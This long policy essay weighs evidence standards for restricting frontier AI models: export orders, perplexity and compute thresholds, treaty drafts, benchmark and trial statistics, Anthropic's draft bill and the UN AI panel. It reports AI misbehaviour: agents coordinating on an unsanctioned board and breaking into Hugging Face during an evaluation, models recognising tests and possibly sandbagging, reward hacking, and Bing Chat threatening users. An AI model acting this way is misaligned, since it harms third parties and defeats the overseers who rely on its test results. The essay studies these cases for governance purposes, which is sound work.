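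The public evidence does little to justify the order, though officials may have had better evidence that they kept secret. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign spy. And if other models could find the same flaws, controlling only Anthropic's would not have kept that ability from foreigners.

Both sides also had other interests. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist, and Anthropic had sued. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal commentary, cites press reports that the order followed a warning to senior officials from another American company. A drug listing requires a formal notice with supporting material, but here a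 private firm seems to have started the process by contacting officials directly.

Reuters reported that the government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States. Taken literally, that demand is as hard to meet as Peru's demand for proof that coca leaf is harmless. Anthropic objected that blocking a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every company, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

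On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. His second letter made no such exemption for Fable 5, the weaker model, which had far more users.

Controlling a model by name requires no measurement and can be done in an afternoon, but the listing is only as reliable a guide to danger as the evidence behind it. A developer can also avoid the control by releasing a slightly different model under a new name, as chemists avoid drug controls by making a new opioid. New versions also appear quickly. By December Anthropic was reporting test results for Fable 5.2, and a treaty body that voted on named models once a year would mostly be voting on old ones.

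### How well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a different measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea in a statement on 30 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

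GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens (*e*^0.99). GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (2.1 tokens), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

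A perplexity threshold would fix the main fault of compute thresholds. When a better training method produces the same model with half the computation, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. Developers can also track perplexity during training, so they could stop when they reach a limit.

However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without these, even a numerical limit on perplexity has no evidence threshold for lifting it.

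There may be little time to work out evidence standards for an AI agreement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which is shorter than the time between annual meetings of a drug or chemicals committee.

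Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection was that perplexity describes only pretraining, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its score.

OpenAI's models show this. Kaplan compared their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability, where higher is better, and IT之家 reports the figures.

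| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three Claude models from the same period had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz similarly pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though they were almost three years apart.

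A limit on perplexity alone could also do harm. Kaplan warned that developers would turn more to reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved somewhat less than its smaller ones. Kaplan cautioned that this result is hard to interpret because the models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

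Comparing models from different companies is harder still. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which no rival can use. A common test set would solve this problem. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects their average loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 800. Another model predicts the passage equally well, so its total is also 800, but it splits the passage into 800 longer tokens. Its average loss is therefore 1.00, which makes it look much weaker. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this.

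But a common test set would be easy to game. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look less capable than it is, and could leave anything resembling the test out of the training data. Pachocki himself says that GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores on code are a poor guide to their general ability, because of what OpenAI had trained them on. A secret test set that changed often would help, if companies trusted whoever kept it.

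Both companies sell the products that any limit would restrict. Kaplan's objection holds up fairly well by the test applied earlier to manufacturers, because he said what he would accept instead. He proposed combining measures of capability after training with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors based inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This package would track danger better than perplexity does, but it would be harder to write into a treaty, since it has at least five parts and someone would have to decide how much each counts.

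The table compares the four triggers.

| Trigger | Tracks danger | Ease of measuring | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year as methods improve | Easy, even before training, once the counting rules are fixed | Fairly easy, through better data, new methods or longer reasoning |
| Tested capability | Closely, if the test resembles the harm | Hard, and possible only once the ability exists | Fairly easy for a company that tests its own models |
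| Name of the model | As well as the evidence behind the decision | No measurement needed | Very easy, by releasing a new version |
| Perplexity | Well for pretraining, badly for later training | Easy within one company, hard between companies | Easy, through the choice of training data |

### Who may move the line

Three detailed drafts all use compute as their trigger. They differ mainly in who may change the threshold.

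| | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Finke, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute; other measures may be added | Training compute | Training compute, taken over from earlier proposals |
| Figures | None given | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model; approval needed above 10²² | No compute figure; 5-year term, 2-year extension, 4 months' notice to withdraw |
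| Who may change the limit | National AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China | The parties, on conditions proposed by a new organisation |
| Evidence required | None specified for the threshold; for each model, the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable | For emergency changes, that inaction poses a security risk | That the world is prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval |

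AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, the institutes examine a model during development if it crosses the compute threshold. Crossing the threshold does not itself ban the model, but governments must pause the work if the institutes find the risk unacceptable. This two-stage design resembles the Stockholm Convention's screening and risk profile. It also makes up for much of what compute lacks, since a simple measure only has to identify which models need a more demanding test.

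The burden of proof is effectively on the developer, because a model cannot go ahead unless the developer convinces the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify what evidence would be enough. They note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so other countries would need to accept its results. If so, the officials judging a company's model would often work for the government that gains most from that company's success. At the time, China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the role.

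Scher and colleagues leave less to judgement. Their draft would require developers to report every training run above 10²² operations in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. It does not require inspectors to give evidence for a refusal, so an inspector could block a rival country's commercial product and claim to be acting out of caution.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, which works like a provisional listing. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. The technical body could also authorise larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, which amounts to an exemption.

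A fixed compute limit allows more capable AI as methods improve, so a veto over changing it would not protect the status quo as vetoes normally do. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would after one year allow what used to take 3 × 10²⁴. To hold abilities steady, the two governments would have to agree on a cut every year, and either could weaken the treaty by refusing. After a little over four years, an ability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take 10²². According to Scher and colleagues, 16 leading AI chips could perform that many operations in about a week, and the draft lets people own that many chips without monitoring. The draft therefore restricts research too, and its limits would be much less useful if it didn't.

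Frequent reviews would also help. One earlier proposal has governments meet at least once a year to revisit the threshold, while two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest doing so every couple of months. If improvement is threefold each year, a limit reviewed yearly would be three times too high by the next meeting, and one reviewed every two months would be about 20% too high.

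Finke deals with the opposite problem, how to loosen a limit once that is safe. A new organisation would spend the five years working out the conditions, and the parties would then have to accept them. The paper rates possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the risk and how easily governments could verify them. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't measure the risk at all. Progress in safety research is a better measure, though harder to judge.

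Finke also expects interested parties on both sides to game the conditions. Companies would work to meet the wording of a condition, whether or not the risk had fallen. If the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident.

The expiry date matters most if the parties cannot agree. They could extend the agreement by two years, but it would apparently end if one of them refused. Deadlock keeps a substance on the list under the drug treaties, whereas here it would free developers from the limit. A government that wanted no limits would therefore have little reason to accept any conditions.

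## Judging the evidence of a dangerous AI capability

Whatever trigger governments chose for an AI agreement, somebody would still have to judge whether a model could do serious harm. Health officials judge evidence using a grading system called GRADE. They trust randomised trials more than observational data, and they mark evidence down if it is biased, imprecise or only loosely related to the question. Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that other fields have more mature methods than AI policy for deciding which evidence is credible. For AI, officials mostly have benchmark scores, trials with people, incident reports and forecasts.

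### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, got 22% right on average, while OpenAI's o3 model got 44%.

Solving laboratory problems on paper is very different from growing a virus, so the score is only indirect evidence of danger. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the simplicity that makes benchmarks easy to run also makes them poor guides to real-world effects. They cite a review that found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general ability. Perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI proposed as a yardstick, is even less directly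 related to any particular harm.

Benchmarks also saturate. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable. On the most carefully checked part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 92% two years later. If a treaty set its limit at 95% on such a test, whether a strong model crossed it would depend on a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answers in the key.

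A low score may only show that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Better tools or instructions can also raise the success rate per attempt.

Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. A model with this ability could behave better in tests than in use, or hide what it can do, though the experiment did not show that any model does.

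Developers run many of these tests themselves, and they decide what to publish. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that "self-assessment is not enough". It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding outside tester.

### Trials with people

A trial can measure harm more directly by comparing people given an AI model with people without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the kind of randomised trial policymakers had been asking for. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

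Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which are too few to conclude that AI gives no help. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 6 in favour of the models, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true doubling.

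The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, which is a reason to run a larger trial. But by the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had already replaced the models the novices used.

### No success in fifty attempts

Small numbers are also a problem when nobody succeeds at all. Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which that chance is still 5%:

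(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which here gives 6%.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

How reassuring 5.8% is depends on who might try and how often. Few people will make many attempts if each one takes a person two months in a laboratory, but if each attempt is a cyberattack that uses a few dollars of computing, a criminal can make 1,000 and expect up to 58 successes.

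The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers who run ten tasks five times each learn less than they would from 50 independent attempts, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. The attempts must also resemble what an attacker would do, because a skilled attempt could succeed even after any number of clumsy ones have failed.

Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine flights without disaster. They say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same formula, nine safe flights are consistent with a loss rate of up to 28%. Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 safe flights are consistent with a rate of up to 12%.

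### Incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

An incident like this shows that a system can do something, which a quiz cannot, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system will do it. The 700 agents were reading one another's messages, so their behavior is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. METR also found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The break-in is therefore good evidence that agents can hack a real company and coordinate without permission, but weaker evidence that they would try to cause a catastrophe.

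Incident records also depend on what companies disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users when it launched in 2023. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. If reporting is patchy, a rise in recorded incidents may mean more accidents, more users or more honest reporting.

### Forecasts

Officials have to rely partly on prediction to judge harms that nobody has yet seen. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months AI agents working together could seize control of "the entire internet", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Amodei knows unpublished facts about advanced models. His company also competes with the others he wants to slow down, although a slowdown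 would bind it too.

The forecast has a deadline, so people can check it by September 2027. But "could" covers anything from a 1% chance to a near certainty, and if the predicted event doesn't happen, that would not refute someone who had meant 10%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Bommasani takes as a model for AI, defines such words with numbers. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The Stockholm Convention's chemicals committee has to decide whether harm is "likely" without any such definition.

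In a 2024 book that Casper and colleagues quote, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more basic objection that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as when a model will pass a given test, but that skill may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

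### Evidence bent towards control

Someone who wants controls can mislead with evidence that is sound within its limits. A forecast, for example, is fair evidence of what an informed person expects, but it becomes misleading once an official report states it as a finding, as UN bodies did with their early assumptions about LSD.

Testers often demonstrate the worst case by removing a model's safeguards and giving it tools and hints, to find the most a determined user could get from it. That maximum is the right figure for deciding whether to guard the model's files against theft, but not for estimating what an ordinary customer will do. A demonstration also needs a comparison with other models. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws as its suspended ones. If so, finding those flaws was not evidence that its models were unusually dangerous.

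Small trials can exaggerate a danger as easily as they can hide one. Suppose 6 of 10 people with access to a model complete a dangerous task, and 3 of 10 without it do. A campaigner could truthfully write that the success rate was twice as high with the model. But if the model made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded anyway, randomly assigning the 20 people to the two groups would still produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 18% of the time.

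Analogies are harder to check than numbers. People who worry about AI often compare it with nuclear power or tobacco, and Casper and colleagues warn of a possible "Chernobyl moment". A comparison can suggest what to look for, such as a long safe record before a sudden failure, but it cannot supply a probability. The lesson also depends on which cases people choose. Casper and colleagues draw on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where the warnings proved right. Someone who chose Egypt's figures on hashish and insanity would learn to distrust such warnings.

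### Evidence-based policy as a reason to wait

Opponents of controls can get the same effect by asking for evidence that nobody could have yet. In 2024 several members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to reject a state AI safety bill, arguing in part that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped create weapons. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A strict requirement for evidence of past harm would rule out any measure to prevent a first catastrophe.

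The experts whom Newsom then asked for advice accepted a broader range of evidence. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counts both observed harm and predictions, including those from simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Casper and colleagues argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more research and more scientific agreement to put off regulation for years, and they see the same tactic in many calls for "evidence-based policy". To show the similarity, they print three unlabelled statements about waiting for better evidence and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from the 2024 letter to Newsom and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate.

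The resemblance shows that the words suit a company that wants delay, but a cautious scientist with nothing to gain would say much the same, so not everyone who uses them is necessarily insincere. A better check, as with producers, is whether those asking for evidence can say what would satisfy them. Casper and colleagues apply a similar check to a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The article calls for lists of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, lists of possible responses and a plan for choosing among them. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague", since nobody could say when researchers had reached them. They also found that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

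Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including outside risk assessments, records of computing use and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, and Britain and the United States had one each.

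The earlier decision rule supports them here, because paperwork is a much lighter burden than a ban. But the burden is not always as negligible as they suggest. Registering a model takes an afternoon, while a thorough outside assessment takes staff, time and access to trade secrets. They concede that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that a democracy should not be shielded from facts about the products it uses.

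### What the other side wants

Most of those who ask for firm evidence do not argue for inaction. The high standard of evidence proposed in the 2024 article applied only to "highly committal" policy, a position close to that of Casper and colleagues on substantive rules. Bommasani acknowledged in 2025 that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but wanted researchers to pursue both aggressively so that governments would not set important policy without consulting scientists.

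Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. Scientific consensus is general agreement among a field's experts, built on such evidence over time. He thinks researchers produce plenty of work on AI, but nobody is responsible for turning it into consensus. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, yet basic facts such as what people use AI models for remained poorly documented. He wants NeurIPS to do this work, with open debate and a record of dissent.

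Under the proposal, the companies that rules would bind would also help produce the evidence, which is the problem that worries Casper and colleagues most. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. Bommasani accepts that the conference also depends on industry money, and thinks the conference can manage this in much the same way as it manages conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. As with the treaty committees, conflict-of-interest rules would catch undeclared ties more easily than shared assumptions.

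By late 2026 the two camps agreed more about what to study. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to gather evidence on how fast AI might improve itself, how quickly people adopt it and what slows its effects. They call AI transformative and say society's resilience is the most neglected defence against its risks. Stronger computer security, for instance, would be worth having even if the worst forecasts were wrong, so governments need less evidence to justify it.

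The remaining dispute is about taking costly measures, such as stopping a model's release, before any serious harm has occurred. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can show whether it is above or below the threshold for action, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

### Who gives American regulators their evidence

US agencies usually ask for public comments before they make a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues used these comments to find out who supplies evidence on AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information that were closely related to AI and were followed by a government response. These came from ten federal agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments under two pages (most of them from individuals), duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files,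 which left 2,664 comments.

A language model then identified the sentences that cited a source. In a test on comments the researchers had marked by hand, it found about 90% of those sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it flagged did cite a source. The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
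| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |

Businesses cited websites far more than anything else. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of the 38, thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

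About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little sign of industry overwhelming regulators with technical information. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen officials' choices, because these groups cite a broad range of sources. That description is generous, because the researchers did not record which side each source supported. A campaign group could cite a hundred papers that all support the same position.

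The finding about self-citation is also less certain for businesses than for universities. The method identifies authors more reliably for research articles than for websites, so it probably missed many cases of companies citing their own web pages. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress. Their most important evidence may be internal test results, which they can mention in a meeting without citing anything.

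### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In autumn 2026 Anthropic sent a few congressional offices a draft bill with an unusually explicit evidence threshold. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

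Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Independent evaluators would review each developer and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The threshold specifies the size of the harm, its source and how soon it must threaten, but not how probable the harm must be. Suppose that suspending a model costs $100 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. By the earlier formula, a judge should suspend the model once the probability of disaster passes about 9%. A judge who took "imminent risk" to mean that disaster was more likely than not would wait much too long.

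Critics thought the bill placed too heavy a burden on the government. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin said the department would have to show in detail why nothing short of blocking the model would work, and that the court would not defer to the department's judgement. He said the bill also required the court to consider harm to the developer but did not require it to consider harm to the public. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and Calvin thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

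Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, mainly because it grants weaker emergency powers and gives agencies less authority to write rules. He saw some sense in limiting the emergency powers if a president might abuse them against a company. He objected most strongly that evaluators would need no licence, which he said would lead them to compete to sell developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

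The bill also drew criticism from the other direction. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said its definition of advanced models was broad enough to cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics two days after the leak. Mowshowitz quotes much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it. He said that the figures for deaths and damage came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. He also promised to clarify the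 wording on state laws and to propose ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes would be irreversible. He also objected that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the bill's limits. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), also found no disclosed incident that caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the limits apply to the harm a model could cause, so a small incident could still help prove a large risk. Cimino said the draft would also require developers to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems.

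Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high standard of evidence, because it had lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks under the June export order. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, which the government had used in June. In early November the bill was still a private draft.

The June framework behind it had included an option that put less of the burden on the government. Under that option, an agency could seek to stop a developer's further releases if the developer had not completed the required evaluations, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. The agency would have to prove only that the evidence was missing, which it could do long before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

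## Safeguards proposed for AI listing decisions

No international committee has the job of recommending AI capabilities for control. The closest equivalent is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Like WHO's drug experts, its members assess evidence for governments, but they have no control list to advise on. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

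### Who sits on the UN panel

An open call in autumn 2025 for the UN's panel on artificial intelligence drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN organisations reviewed them, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 people for the 40 seats, so governments had no other candidates to choose from.

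In February 2026 the General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* quotes the American objection that the panel was an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. The members' three-year term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

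Four of the forty members of the UN's AI panel have their main job at a big American technology company. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Because of these four, Oweke doubts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. Oweke works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The panel also includes a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, whom Oweke does not count. Some members also have ties to governments. One chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan helps to fund the panel.

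The other funders are Germany, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology industry money. The founding resolution included a request that Guterres support the panel "within existing resources". In February a journalist asked him how an organisation running out of money could do that, and he replied that he had no doubt about finding funds, according to a United Nations transcript.

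### Rules the panel has to write for itself

During the negotiations, governments broadly agreed to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but they disagreed on how far to keep governments out. Developing countries wanted governments to give administrative guidance and to have more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke reports that governments settled for a vague resolution, which does not say how the panel should get its rules of procedure.

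At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, all member governments jointly set the working rules, including those on conflicts of interest, but the AI panel has to write its own. Guterres told its first meeting, in March 2026, that it would establish its working methods within a few months, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. This arrangement keeps governments from bending the rules, but it also lets the experts decide how strictly to police themselves.

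The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had about three months to produce its first report, which came out on 1 July. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time officials have firm evidence about AI. It also acknowledged some gaps, concluding, for example, that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

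The panel's mandate bars it from considering military uses of AI, and this limit would matter for a listing. It therefore could not have fully assessed the reason the United States gave in June for suspending exports of two Anthropic models, which was that foreign military intelligence might use them.

The panel is also supposed to synthesise existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025), a business lobby, had asked for wording to make clear that the panel "does not conduct new research". Such a limit is defensible, because forty experts with other jobs could hardly run a testing laboratory. But a panel that cannot order its own tests has to rely on tests others have already run, and for the most advanced models those are often the developer's.

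### Five measures for independence

A week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not check the panel's independence. The panel had named its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. It had warned that developers often assess their own systems, but relied heavily on developers' evidence without explaining how it corrected for this. The panel also did not explain how it had chosen its priorities, and its emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some prominent members.

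flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, traces the panel's account of one Anthropic model's hacking ability to three sources. Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is by a participant in the company's security project. These sources may be accurate, but they don't independently confirm one another because they all come from the same project.

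Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They slightly overstate the panel's position by quoting it as admitting that "no member endorses every point", when the panel wrote that no member "is expected to" do so.

They propose five measures. The panel could adopt the first three itself, while the last two need action from governments and the UN Secretariat.

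| Proposed measure | Nearest thing in place |
|---|---|
| Publish how the panel weighs evidence, sets priorities and decides when members disagree | A statement that the report reflects "broad consensus" |
| Publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and replies to experts' comments | The number of meetings held |
| Present competing views, and say how strong the evidence is for each | A list of subjects on which the panel cannot draw confident conclusions |
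| Publish members' interests and donors' terms, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules for stepping aside | A duty on members to disclose interests, and a list of donors |
| Pool the funding, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat | Drafting staff who answer to the panel on content and to the UN University on administration |

Tucker and colleagues asked whether states could filter the AI panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. According to the United Nations, the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval, so the panel is better protected on this point than they feared.

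The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed some of the criticism about evidence, though the panel did not present it as a reply. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), issued on 21 September, is a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It separates what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty about one as a sign of safety either.

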